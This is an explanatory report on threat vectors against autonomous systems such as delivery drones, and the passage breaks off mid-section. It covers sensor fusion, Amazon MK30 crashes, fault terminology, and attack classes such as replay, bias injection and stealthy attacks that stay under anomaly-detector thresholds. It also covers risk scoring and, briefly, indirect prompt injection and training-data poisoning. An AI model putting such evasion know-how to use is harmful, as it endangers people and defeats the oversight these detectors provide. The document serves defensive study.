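# Threat Vectors Against Autonomous Systems: How They Degrade Performance and How Susceptibility Is Tracked

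## How autonomous systems work and how they fail

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts towards a goal without a human directing each step. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars, uncrewed ships, spacecraft, many industrial controllers, and software agents that work on files and messages. Ron Birk and colleagues at The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit that advises government space programmes, define a threat vector as a means of attacking such a system or degrading its performance or the quality of its operations. Their definition includes solar storms and worn parts as well as deliberate attacks. All threat vectors act on the parts that let the system run by itself: its sensors, the calculations its computer makes from sensor data, and the motors or commands that carry out its decisions.

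### The control loop of a delivery drone

Amazon's Prime Air service delivers parcels in several US states with a drone called the MK30. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says the drone weighs about 78 pounds (35 kg), cruises at up to 73 miles an hour (117 km/h) and has a range of 7.5 miles (12 km). It rises vertically on six propellers, switches to winged flight to cruise, and drops its package from about 13 feet (4 m), according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

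Throughout a flight, a delivery drone's computer repeats four steps: sensing, state estimation, planning and control. For sensing, a typical drone carries a receiver for satellite navigation (GNSS, of which GPS is one system), accelerometers and gyroscopes that measure its motion, a pressure sensor for height, cameras, and often a lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. In state estimation, the computer uses these readings to estimate where the drone is, how it is moving and what is around it. In planning, it compares that estimate with the goal and picks a path. In control, it converts the path into motor speeds. The motors move the drone, the sensors detect the change, and the cycle starts again. Flight controllers on small drones commonly run the innermost part of this loop several hundred times a second, while the route may stay the same for minutes.

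The planning and control steps get information about the world only through the state estimate. Software that stops the motors at a height of zero will stop them whenever the estimated height is zero, whatever the true height, even if the code has no errors.

### State estimation and the Kalman filter

No single sensor is good enough alone. A satellite receiver gives a position that does not drift, but it is often off by a few metres and updates only a few times a second. Accelerometers respond almost at once, but the computer must add up their readings to get a position, and small errors add up too. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position off by 18 metres after one minute. Sensor fusion combines several sensors into one estimate, so that each compensates for the weaknesses of the others.

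The standard tool for this is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It keeps a running average of prediction and measurement, weighted by trust in each. "Trust" here means a number, the variance, which is the square of the typical error. Suppose the drone's last known height and speed predict a height of 60 metres, with a typical error of 2 metres (variance 4). The lidar reads 63 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre (variance 1). The filter computes a weight

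K = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

and moves the prediction by that fraction of the disagreement:

new estimate = 60 + 0.8 × (63 − 60) = 62.4 metres.

The variance of the new estimate is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8, a typical error of about 0.9 metres, which is smaller than the error of the prediction or the lidar alone. If motion follows linear equations and the designers have the variances right, no other method gives a smaller average squared error.

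The designers supply those variances as assumptions, and the filter's accuracy depends on them. If the same filter runs on a drone hovering at 66 metres and a faulty lidar reads zero, the estimate drops to 66 + 0.8 × (0 − 66) = 13.2 metres in one cycle. If the next cycle starts with the same uncertainties, it drops to 2.6 metres. The estimate is then wrong by more than 60 metres, but the calculated typical error is still 0.9 metres because the formula for the variance does not include the reading. Practical filters usually discard a reading that lies too far from the prediction (the gap is called the residual). This stops crude cases like this one but is less effective against an error that grows slowly.

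### What the drone depends on outside itself

Much of the input to an autonomous system's control loop comes from outside the system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines one system's dependence on another as the extent to which the other system's dependability affects its own. The paper defines trust as accepted dependence. A system that has no means of coping with another system's failures trusts that system, even if nobody chose that arrangement.

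Satellite navigation signals give a drone its position and the exact time. Without them, it can navigate for a while using its accelerometers and cameras, but its position error grows. A radio link carries position reports to a ground station and commands back to the drone. If the link drops, the drone has only the instructions its designers stored for that situation. Many crewed aircraft broadcast their positions, and a drone with a suitable receiver can use these broadcasts to keep clear of them, but it must rely on its own sensors to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. Drone traffic is growing, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) cites an FAA forecast of 1.18 million commercial drones in the United States by 2029.

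Maps and surveys go out of date, sometimes within hours. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones flew into the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The crane had gone up between 7:30 and 8:00 that morning, and the first drone struck it at 9:49, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, which draws on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The crane operator had stopped work and was investigating the first strike when the second drone hit. According to FLYING, the first drone's last broadcast put it at about 200 feet, its planned altitude, while the crane's boom could reach about 300 feet.

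The MK30 has equipment for detecting and avoiding obstacles, and DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) attributes the collisions to a failure of either that equipment or preflight planning. Both may well have failed, since an out-of-date survey would put a drone on course for the crane's boom, and obstacle detection is meant to prevent the resulting collision. Amazon's announced response addressed the surveys, with closer visual inspections of the landscape for obstacles such as cranes. MK30s have also hit wires. One clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025, and a year later another hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit, as Betz (2026) reported in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*.

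### Faults, errors and failures

Autonomous systems also depend on software updates, which change the machine itself. On 16 December 2024, at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, an MK30 drone released its package, flew back to its landing pad and cut power to all six propellers while still 217 feet (66 m) up. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 m). Faulty lidar readings had led the software to register a landing, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). The NTSB found that the probable cause was an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, according to the copy of its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

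Bloomberg's report, citing NTSB documents, adds that the update had made it easier for rain to confuse the lidar. FLYING disputes that there was rain, noting that the NTSB's final report found none in the area that day. The sources agree that a software update led to the wrong altitude, but what triggered the error that morning is less certain.

Avižienis and colleagues name three stages of such an accident. A *failure* occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. At Pendleton, this was the loss of thrust. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, here the false altitude and the false conclusion that the drone had landed. A *fault* is the proven or supposed cause of an error, here the defect that came with the update. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and an error can remain in memory without doing harm.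 The first drone had flown out and made its delivery before it failed. Either the defect was dormant until the return leg, or it had already corrupted the altitude, which nothing depended on until the landing.

Whether a problem counts as a failure or a fault depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A wrong distance reading is a failure of the lidar but an external fault for the flight computer that receives it.

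This vocabulary applies unchanged to attacks. Avižienis and colleagues call an attack a malicious external fault. An external fault of any kind generally needs a *vulnerability*, an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. They compare an intruder who exploits a software flaw to radiation that gets through a gap in shielding. The shared terms came from two fields that had each found their scope too narrow. Dependability engineers had studied accidents and neglected malice, while security specialists had concentrated on secrecy.

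A *fail-halt* system stops when it fails, while a *fail-safe* system has only minor failures. Stopping is often safe for a factory robot, but it can be dangerous for an aircraft. As Pendleton showed, halting the motors is right on the ground but disastrous at 66 metres. When the MK30 has trouble in the air, it responds with a contingency landing, in which it changes to vertical flight and scans the ground for a clear spot. It made one after striking the cable in Waco. But something has to trigger the landing, and a wrong altitude won't do so unless a check flags the error.

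### Why redundancy sometimes fails

Designers usually protect against a faulty part by adding a redundant one. Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs that push in when the aircraft touches the ground. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources, in the account at Claims Journal, said the software confirmed a landing when two of these three sensors agreed. Under that rule, a lidar reading of zero at 66 metres would not have confirmed a landing, because neither switch would have been pressed. The MK30 has no squat switches. Amazon called the report misleading, said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and called it irresponsible to assume that those sensors would have prevented an accident.

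Voting among three sensors works well when they fail independently. If each is wrong on one landing in a hundred (p = 0.01), the chance that at least two are wrong together is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 in 10,000. If a shared cause, such as a software defect, also makes all three wrong on one landing in a thousand, the vote goes wrong about 13 times in 10,000. Better sensors would lower that figure only slightly, because about 10 of those 13 failures come from the shared cause.

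Failures of this type are called common-mode failures. Avižienis and colleagues accept identical copies as a defence against random hardware faults, but a consistent design defect is present in every copy. Their remedy is design diversity, the use of separate designs that do the same job. A lidar and a switch are diverse in this sense, since dust that interferes with a laser need not affect a metal prong. The two switches were alike, though, so if mud had jammed both, they could have outvoted a healthy lidar. The same problem applies to a whole fleet. The second drone at Pendleton was no backup for the first, because it was the same model with the same software. The FAA document describes the MK30 as having "redundancy for critical systems", but that phrase does not specify which faults the duplicates have in common.

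Sensor fusion has the same weakness. If two height sensors each have an error variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.5 when the errors are independent and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. A filter designed on the assumption of independence will calculate 0.5 in both cases. Redundancy can also hide a sensor failure. When two good sensors outvote a dead one, the drone flies normally, and unless something reports the loss, it takes off next time with no margin for another failure.

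### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify harm by the property it damages. *Confidentiality* means that information is not disclosed without authorisation. A drone loses it when an outsider obtains its camera footage or its list of customers' addresses. *Integrity* means that the system is not improperly altered. Someone who changes the drone's stored route or adds altered code to an update violates it. *Availability* means that the system is ready to provide correct service. Interference that blocks satellite navigation and keeps the drone on the ground removes availability, even if every file on board remains intact and secret.

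For a machine that moves, loss of integrity is usually the most dangerous, because the machine keeps acting despite it. The properties can also conflict. A drone that lands at the first doubtful reading is safer but completes less of its work, and Avižienis and colleagues say designers have to trade off safety and availability.

The security sense of these words does not cover the Pendleton update. Amazon was testing its own software, so there was no unauthorised alteration or security breach. Avižienis and colleagues define integrity in terms of "improper" change, which is broader than "unauthorised" change, so under their definition an approved but defective update can also damage integrity.

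### What autonomy changes

Sensors also give wrong readings on piloted aircraft, but a pilot whose altimeter drops to zero in mid-air can look out of the window. An autonomous drone has such a cross-check only if somebody built it in. A remote supervisor is a partial substitute at best, since the position and height on the supervisor's screen normally come from the drone's own state estimate. The supervisor also has very little time to react, because the control loop can act on a bad reading within milliseconds, and an object that falls from 66 metres reaches the ground in about four seconds. The Aerospace Corporation's paper says that humans cannot keep up with operating such systems in real time, and concludes that the tools that monitor them must be autonomous too.

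*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a workshop series, sets out what the loop needs to work. Sensor signals and motor commands must arrive unmodified. Sensing, interpreting and acting must together meet strict time limits. All of this has to run on limited power and processing capacity, which defences against attack also draw on. An attacker or an accident can do damage by disrupting any of these requirements. A signal that arrives intact but late can be as harmful as a false one, because the drone has moved in the meantime.

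Learned components, such as the neural networks that detect obstacles in camera images, use a large set of numerical weights set by training on examples instead of rules written by engineers. After an ordinary update, an engineer can compare the old and new code line by line, but retraining may change all the weights at once, and the engineer can only test the result on a sample of situations. No published account indicates that the Pendleton update changed a learned component, so conventional code alone may have caused those crashes. Topcu and colleagues consider design-time verification insufficient for systems that learn. They want engineers to treat the first approval as provisional and to keep checking, for as long as the system is in use, that the assumptions behind it still hold.

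The Tolleson drones flew under an FAA exemption, and the agency's general rule for drones flying beyond their operators' sight, Part 108, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

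## What a threat vector is and how one is characterised

Ron Birk and colleagues defined threat vectors in a footnote to a policy paper of June 2018, the Center for Space Policy and Strategy's *Assuring Operations of Autonomous Systems*. Their definition covers anything that makes a system do its job less well, whether or not anybody meant it to. The Aerospace Corporation, to which the centre belongs, lists eight kinds in the paper:

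| Kind | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Malicious software, or intrusion into a system's command and control |
| Orbital debris | Collisions of spacecraft with satellite fragments and micrometeorites |
| Space weather | Energetic particles from solar eruptions that affect electronics |
| Human error | Wrong commands, programming mistakes, flaws in design or manufacture |
| Sensor degradation | Changes over time in how a sensor measures, and in the actions that follow |
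| Component failure | Breakdown from age, heat, electrical overload, radiation, shock, wear and other causes |
| Radio interference | Intentional or unintentional effects of poor management of the radio spectrum |
| Unintended actions of intelligent systems | Changes in behaviour over time as learned components evolve |

The list reflects the needs of space operators, and its entries overlap. A solar storm that destroys a memory chip is both space weather and a component failure. The Pendleton crashes come under human error, since a defective software update led to the wrong altitude. Deliberate jamming is hard to classify, because a jammer ignores the spectrum rules however well a regulator manages them. Throwing a stone at a drone fits none of the eight kinds. Both jamming and stone-throwing meet the definition, so the definition is a better test of what counts as a threat vector than the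 list.

Two hypothetical cases in the paper help explain why it groups attacks with accidents. In one, an instrument on a weather satellite loses its calibration during a severe storm. Its readings look normal on their own, and a forecasting system that uses them fails to warn people. In the other, an attacker alters the data used to train a missile warning system, which then dismisses real launches as false alarms. Both cases end in a missing warning, and the operators have to look for the problem by comparison. They can check the satellite's readings against other instruments and test the missile warning system on inputs with known answers.

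The broad definition covers both attacks and accidents, which call for different assumptions. Lautenbach (2025), in *Automotive Cybersecurity*, separates cybersecurity, which deals with intentional manipulation, from safety, which deals mainly with random faults, although both protect the same people. An operator can estimate from past records how often a motor bearing wears out, but such records are much less useful for predicting attacks, because an attacker chooses the moment and can change method when a defence appears.

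### Threat vectors and related security terms

A hypothetical example helps to distinguish several similar terms that security specialists use. Suppose that technicians at a delivery company load each drone's route from a laptop over a cable. Someone tampers with the laptop so that it changes the route file during the transfer, and one leg of the flight now passes through a construction crane. The example is realistic, since *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on unmanned vehicles by Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh, cites documented cases in which compromised maintenance laptops installed backdoors in flight controllers.

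The *threat actor* is whoever tampered with the laptop. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), the car industry's security standard, usually known as 21434, calls a person, group or organisation in this role an "attacker". A *threat* is a potential cause of harm, and it exists before anyone acts on it. In this case, the threat is the possibility that somebody will send a drone along a false route.

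A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. The drone has one if it accepts a route file without checking who wrote it. In ISO/SAE's standard, a *weakness* is any defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and it becomes a vulnerability only when it can form part of a deliberate attack. A gap in radiation shielding that no attacker could use is therefore only a weakness under that standard, but it is a vulnerability under Avižienis and colleagues' older definition.

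The *attack vector* is the path the attacker takes to reach the system, here the laptop and its cable. The *attack surface* is every point where an attacker could affect the drone, including its memory card slot, radio link, satellite receiver and cameras. The *threat vector* is whatever makes the drone operate worse, in this case a false route delivered through the laptop. A solar storm is also a threat vector, but it has no attack vector or threat actor.

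### The attacker's knowledge and access

Control engineers characterise an attack by what the attacker needs. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) classifies attacks along three axes: how much the attacker knows about the system beforehand, which data they can read, and which data or physical parts they can alter.

Their model has a machine, a controller and an anomaly detector. The detector computes the residual r, the gap between readings and prediction, and raises an alarm when

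‖r‖ ≥ δ_r + δ_α.

Here δ_r allows for ordinary noise, and δ_α is a margin that keeps false alarms rare. An attack is stealthy if the residual stays below this threshold the whole time. It succeeds if it pushes the machine out of a defined set of safe states. The attacker's action at step k is

a_k = g(K, I_k),

where K is the prior knowledge, I_k is the data read so far, and g is the attacker's plan. The channels that the attacker can alter limit which actions are possible.

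| Attack | Prior knowledge | Reads data | Alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | None | Yes | Nothing |
| Denial of service | None | No | Blocks readings or commands |
| Replay | None for the data part | Yes | The channels it has recorded |
| Zero-dynamics | Exact model of the machine | No | Commands to the motors or valves |
| Bias injection | Limited model | No | Readings or commands |
| Covert | Complete | Yes | All readings and commands |

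In a replay attack, the attacker records normal sensor readings and plays them back while doing something else to the machine. The attacker does not need to understand the machine to make the readings look normal, because they were recorded during normal operation. Teixeira and colleagues describe one mode of Stuxnet, malware that reportedly disrupted an industrial control system, as a replay attack. Replay is harder when the attacker controls only some of the sensors, because the others will register the physical change unless the attacker knows the machine well enough to avoid affecting their readings.

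A zero-dynamics attack uses exact knowledge of the machine instead of recorded data. In some machines, certain combinations of internal changes cancel out at the sensors. For example, if a single gauge measures the total contents of two water tanks, pumping water from one to the other doesn't change the reading, even when one tank is about to overflow. In Teixeira and colleagues' mathematics, the false command has the form a_k = gν^k, where g is now a fixed direction and ν is a number determined by the machine's physics. If ν is 1.1, the command grows to about 117 times its original size in 50 steps, but if ν is 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.5 per cent of its original size and does little damage. Some machines are therefore much more exposed to this attack than others, whatever the attacker's skill.

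Bias injection adds a constant false offset to readings or commands. The attacker introduces it gradually so that the residual never jumps, and keeps it small enough to stay within the margin δ_α. The bias is detectable in principle, but Teixeira and colleagues showed on a laboratory system of four water tanks that it can go unnoticed when introduced slowly. Denial of service is the easiest of these attacks to notice because data go missing, though operators may blame a poor network.

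The tampered laptop is hard to place in this space. The attacker needs some knowledge of the route format, can read the planned route, and can alter one file before take-off. During the flight, however, the sensor readings reach the controller intact, the controller's commands reach the motors intact, and no one interferes with the airframe. Teixeira and colleagues define normal behaviour by these conditions. The drone follows the altered route accurately, so the residual stays small until the drone reaches the crane. The framework describes attacks on the signals inside a control loop, but this attacker has changed the goal the loop is given.

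### Communication link and life stage

Classifying attacks by where and when they enter a system works better for the laptop. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh built a grid for unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles, ships and submarines. It sorts attacks by communication link, such as cable, radio, light beam, underwater sound, mobile network or satellite, and by phase: before deployment, during operation or after deployment. Each cell lists the known attacks, the traces they leave and the methods for detecting them.

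The reviewers assigned 1,899 studies to this grid, out of 2,935 distinct records from a database search. They accepted or rejected nearly all the records on title and abstract, retrieving the full text of only 16 doubtful ones at that stage. The total therefore measures how much researchers have written, not how well they have established each attack.

The grid shows differences between links that a list of attack types would hide. A drone on an optical fibre tether is immune to radio jamming because its commands don't travel by radio, but someone with access to the fibre can tap it. Having several links should make a vehicle harder to cut off, but it may also let an attacker block the strongest link and force the vehicle onto one with weaker protection. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh call this the redundancy paradox. The phases matter because trust changes between them. Technicians often treat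 a maintenance port as safe, and they use the same port for fault-finding, software updates and route files.

The laptop belongs in the cell for wired links before deployment. The traces listed for this phase include unfamiliar USB devices on the maintenance computer, unexplained attempts to write to its logs, and route files changed without a recorded edit. A changed file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, will also no longer match the approved version's hash.

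For wired links, Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh describe a check in which the vehicle records hashes of its software and settings, and a trusted maintenance tool verifies them before a route is accepted. In this case the maintenance tool may be the tampered laptop, so the check has to run somewhere the attacker doesn't control. The survey also cites work that recommends signed route files and independent validation on board the vehicle. Much of the evidence for this phase comes from industrial and other embedded systems, so applying it to drones relies partly on their equipment being similar.

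The grid doesn't show when the damage happens or how bad it would be. The cell for the false route shows that it entered over a cable before the flight, but the damage happens in the air, perhaps hours later. The grid also suits cameras and lidars poorly, since an object in front of a lens can mislead the drone without using any communication link.

### Catalogues of attack techniques

Security teams also use catalogues, which give known attack techniques standard names so that organisations can compare incidents and check their defences. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs government research centres, publishes ATT&CK for ICS, which covers industrial control systems, and ATLAS, which covers AI systems. The Aerospace Corporation publishes SPARTA for spacecraft, and Auto-ISAC, the car industry's body for sharing security information, publishes a matrix for vehicles. All four catalogues show the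 attacker's successive aims as columns and list the techniques for achieving each aim below it.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks on learned components, compiled for NIST, the US standards institute. It classifies an attack by five properties: the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and access, and knowledge. The last two correspond closely to Teixeira and colleagues' axes. Life-cycle stage is also one dimension of Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh's grid, although for a learned component the stages include training, when an attacker may be able to alter the training examples.

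Vassilev and colleagues divide the NIST taxonomy mainly into predictive AI, such as a network that recognises road signs, and generative AI, such as a chatbot. Under each, they sort techniques by the property the attacker violates. For predictive systems, *evasion* violates integrity by altering an input so that the model misjudges it, for instance by mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. An *energy-latency* attack violates availability through inputs that make the model use extra time or power. A technique can appear more than once, so the taxonomy has more entries than techniques. For example, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a generative model reads, appears under availability, integrity and privacy.

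The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues excludes failures without an adversary, such as ordinary inaccuracy, so it leaves out the eighth kind of threat vector on the 2018 list, unintended actions of intelligent systems. An engineer who used only this taxonomy would look for someone corrupting a model's training data but could overlook a model whose behaviour had drifted by itself.

The tampered laptop has no entry there either, if conventional code reads the route file. Even if a learned obstacle detector then missed the crane, that would be plain inaccuracy. ATT&CK for ICS is a closer match, because industrial plants also depend on maintenance computers and stored settings. But a delivery drone differs somewhat from a factory controller, a car or a spacecraft, so its owner has to assemble a description from several catalogues. That description would include a name for each of the attacker's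 moves, but no estimate of how likely the moves are or how much harm they would do to this drone.

### Scores for severity and risk

Scores are meant to provide such an estimate. The most widely used is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. It rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10. A score of 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or more is critical, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), a comparison of four scoring systems. Version 4 is the newest, but version 3 was still the most common in 2025.

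Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, work through a version 3 score for robots made by the company Robotis. The robots' control protocol lacked an authorisation check, so an attacker on the network could take control. The score has one part for how easy the attack is and another for its impact:

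exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.56)] = 5.18.

The four factors after 8.22 stand for an attack over a network, low complexity, no account needed and no help needed from a user. The three terms in brackets stand for no loss of confidentiality, high loss of integrity and high loss of availability. The sum is just under 9.07, which CVSS rounds up to 9.1 and rates as critical.

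The same formula can score the drone's failure to check its route file. If the attacker needs physical access to the drone's port, the first factor falls from 0.85 to 0.20 and exploitability becomes 0.91. With a high loss of integrity and no other loss, impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The score is 4.6 (medium). If the drone accepted the same file over a network, the score would be 7.5 (high), although the crash would be the same.

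Under ISO/SAE's standard, analysts rate a whole attack and its consequences. They identify what could go wrong for road users, rate its impact, list the paths by which an attacker could cause it, and rate each path's feasibility. They then combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard covers road vehicles, but analysts can apply its method to drones by analogy. Lautenbach explains that UN Regulation 155, which is binding in at least 54 countries, requires a documented risk assessment before a new vehicle can get approval.

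The standard lets the user choose how to rate feasibility and gives three example methods, but the choice between them can determine the rating. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, tested all three on attacks that need physical access. One method rates feasibility only by the attacker's route, so a network attack is rated high and a physical attack very low. Another uses the exploitability part of CVSS, which cannot exceed 0.91 for a physical attack, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. Both methods therefore give a physical attack the lowest rating, however weak the device is. Extracting a whole fleet's secret key through an open test port gets the same rating as extracting a key from a specially hardened chip.

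The remaining method adds points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attacker needs. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low. Breier and Hou's attacker profiles include a workshop employee with authorised access for hours or days, which suits the laptop case. Suppose this person needs up to a week (1 point), is proficient but not expert (3), knows some restricted details (3), has a moderate opportunity (4) and uses standard equipment (0):

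1 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 11.

Feasibility is high. If working out the route format and the attack took up to six months, the first term would be 17, the total would be 27, and feasibility would be very low. Once somebody publishes the method, the total for the next attacker falls back to 11 or below, even though the drone hasn't changed. If the impact is severe, the risk value rises from 2 to 5. Breier and Hou found similar swings for real hardware attacks, one of which could get any of the four ratings depending on who the attacker was and what was already public.

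The rating also depends on which paths the analyst considers. Someone who tampers with the laptop by hand and plugs it into the drone follows a physical path, which the simplest method rates very low. Someone who infects the laptop over the internet follows a network path, which the same method rates high. The standard suggests using the highest rating among the paths, so an analyst who overlooks the internet path will underestimate the risk. Maintenance functions deserve particular attention for this reason. In seven of ten published attacks on car components that Breier and Hou examined, the attackers used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function. Only four included an attack on encryption itself.

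### Physical consequences

Mayoral Vilches and colleagues object that CVSS was made for ordinary computers and ignores bodily harm. They work for security companies, one of which specialises in robots, and were proposing a rival score, so they had an interest in finding faults. But their central point follows from the formula, whose impact terms cover confidentiality, integrity and availability but not injury. The drone's unchecked route file scores 4.6, and a payroll computer that accepted altered files through a physical port would score the same.

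They also criticise the low weight for physical attacks, which is based on the assumption that the machine is in a guarded server room. Many robots work in public places where anyone can touch them. In the drone's case, the weight of 0.20 accounts for the whole gap between 4.6 and 7.5.

Their main example is weaker. A small device that plugs into a car's diagnostic port has "password" as its default password, and a nearby attacker could use it to operate the car's controls and perhaps cause a crash. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues get a score of 7.6, or 8.8 if the analyst records that the harm spreads beyond the device itself, and consider this 1.2-point difference far too small when lives are at stake. But their inputs rate the loss of integrity as low, which is odd for an attack that can take over a car. With a high loss of integrity, the formula gives 9.6, which is critical. CVSS can therefore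 give a dangerous flaw a high score, but the score is high because the attacker gains extensive control, and it would be the same if the device controlled something harmless.

Version 4 partly addresses the objection. SecurityWeek reported that FIRST, with industrial and connected devices in mind, added safety ratings to two of the version's four groups of measures. *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (2026), a paper on security compliance in critical infrastructure, states that a safety rating in the *supplemental* group does not directly change the base score. The *environmental* group lets an organisation adjust the score to its own circumstances, so the delivery company could account for people under the flight path.

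Few readers of a published score will see that adjustment, because the US National Vulnerability Database supplies only base ratings and leaves the environmental and supplemental ones to users. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification states that the base score assumes a reasonable worst case across the places where a product is used, but the base formula still expresses that worst case as losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The objection therefore applies to the published base score, but much less to a score that the operator has completed.

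This does not hold for ISO/SAE's method, which counts safety as one of four categories of impact, along with financial, operational and privacy damage. The criteria for the impact levels come from the car industry's functional safety standard, according to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026). The method's weak point is how it rates feasibility. An analyst can rate the drone's crash as severe and still get a risk value of 2 out of 5, because the example methods treat the need for physical access as a strong barrier.

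CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses a decision tree instead of a single number. The tree, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, has branches for safety, the effect on the organisation's mission, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and whether they could automate the attack. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* reproduces the table that combines mission and public well-being. Irreversible harm to the public gives a result of "high" even when the system's role in the mission is minimal, so a route file that could send a drone into a crowd would rate high at any company. Every other flaw that could kill someone would also rate high, and the company would have to use the remaining branches to decide which to repair first.

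## What degraded performance means and how it is measured

A risk score estimates how bad an attack could be, but it doesn't measure how much worse the system actually works. An operator can measure that at three levels. The narrowest is a component's error, such as a radar missing an object. The next is the system's performance, such as whether a car brakes in time. The broadest is the quality of the whole operation, meaning whether the job gets done safely, on time, completely and at acceptable cost. Any of these can get worse while another stays the same, so the result depends on which one the operator measures.

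### Components, systems and operations

*Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues, 2021) simulates a car with automatic emergency braking. The car drives at 25 km/h towards a pedestrian who steps out from behind stationary vehicles, while an attacker jams its radar. The jammed radar detected the pedestrian only at a distance close to zero, and a car that relied on it alone crashed. When the software combined the radar's detections with a camera's, the car stopped safely. The jamming was the same in both runs, so measuring only the radar's error would not have shown any difference between the two cars.

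A system can also perform badly when no part of it is faulty. To filter out false detections, the simulated car accepts an object as real only if the sensors detect it in at least M of N successive readings. Shimizu and colleagues compared a 2-out-of-2 rule with a 9-out-of-12 rule. They had expected longer processing to make the car easier to attack, and the car crashed under more of the jamming conditions with the 9-out-of-12 rule. If the sensors report ten times a second, nine detections take at least 0.9 seconds even when every sensor works perfectly, and a car at 25 km/h covers about 6 metres in that time. The 2-out-of-2 rule made the car safer but less comfortable to ride in, because the car sometimes braked too soon.

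A large loss of system performance sometimes has little effect on the operation the system supports. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (Ligo, Kott and Linkov, 2021) cites a simulation of cyberattacks on a military system in which one attack cut the system's performance by 50 per cent without much effect on the mission. The analysts measured the mission by figures such as the number of plans developed and flights flown. Ligo and colleagues took the result as evidence of a high ability to absorb attacks. It could also mean that the system had spare capacity at the time, or that a count of flights is too coarse a measure, since a flight that leaves an hour late still counts.

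The opposite happens with the tampered maintenance laptop. The components and the control loop perform normally, but the operation fails completely when the drone hits the crane.

### Mission as a security property

Confidentiality, integrity and availability don't clearly separate attacks that threaten a drone's mission from those that don't. An attacker who alters the drone's route and one who alters an old entry in its maintenance log both violate integrity, but only the altered route is likely to bring down the aircraft. In the magazine *Aerospace and Electronic Systems*, Fouda (2018) proposed adding a fourth property for unmanned aircraft, the integrity of the mission, and called the result CIA+M. Analysts would check every threat against all four properties, whether it came through software, radio or physical contact, and would give the highest priority to threats that affect the mission.

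The proposal correctly ranks the altered route above the altered log, but it gives no way to rank two threats that both affect the mission, because M records whether a threat interferes with the mission, not how much of the mission is lost. In a companion model, Fouda ranks attack vectors by giving each a weight of 3, 5, 7 or 10, depending on whether an analyst judges its impact low, medium, high or unacceptable. The proposal's case study is theoretical and covers three threats, so it provides no evidence on whether two analysts would agree.

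The analyst must also decide what the mission is. If an outsider copies a drone's camera footage while it delivers a parcel, the delivery succeeds and only confidentiality suffers, but on a police surveillance flight, secrecy may be part of the mission. Ligo and colleagues also favour measuring mission accomplishment over technical functionality, but they warn that it may be even harder, because a mission can depend on a system in indirect ways that nobody has mapped.

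### Residuals, thresholds and detectors

An operator usually can't observe the quality of an operation while it is under way. What the computer can check at every step is the residual, which compares the sensors' readings with the predictions of a mathematical model of the machine. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, a review of two decades of research, write the comparison as

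r[k] = V(y[k] − Cx̂[k]).

Here y[k] denotes the readings that arrive at step k, x̂[k] is the model's estimate of the machine's state, C converts that estimate into expected readings, and V scales the differences between the received and expected readings. Designers set an alarm threshold τ and choose a rule that turns the residual r[k] into a number to compare with τ.

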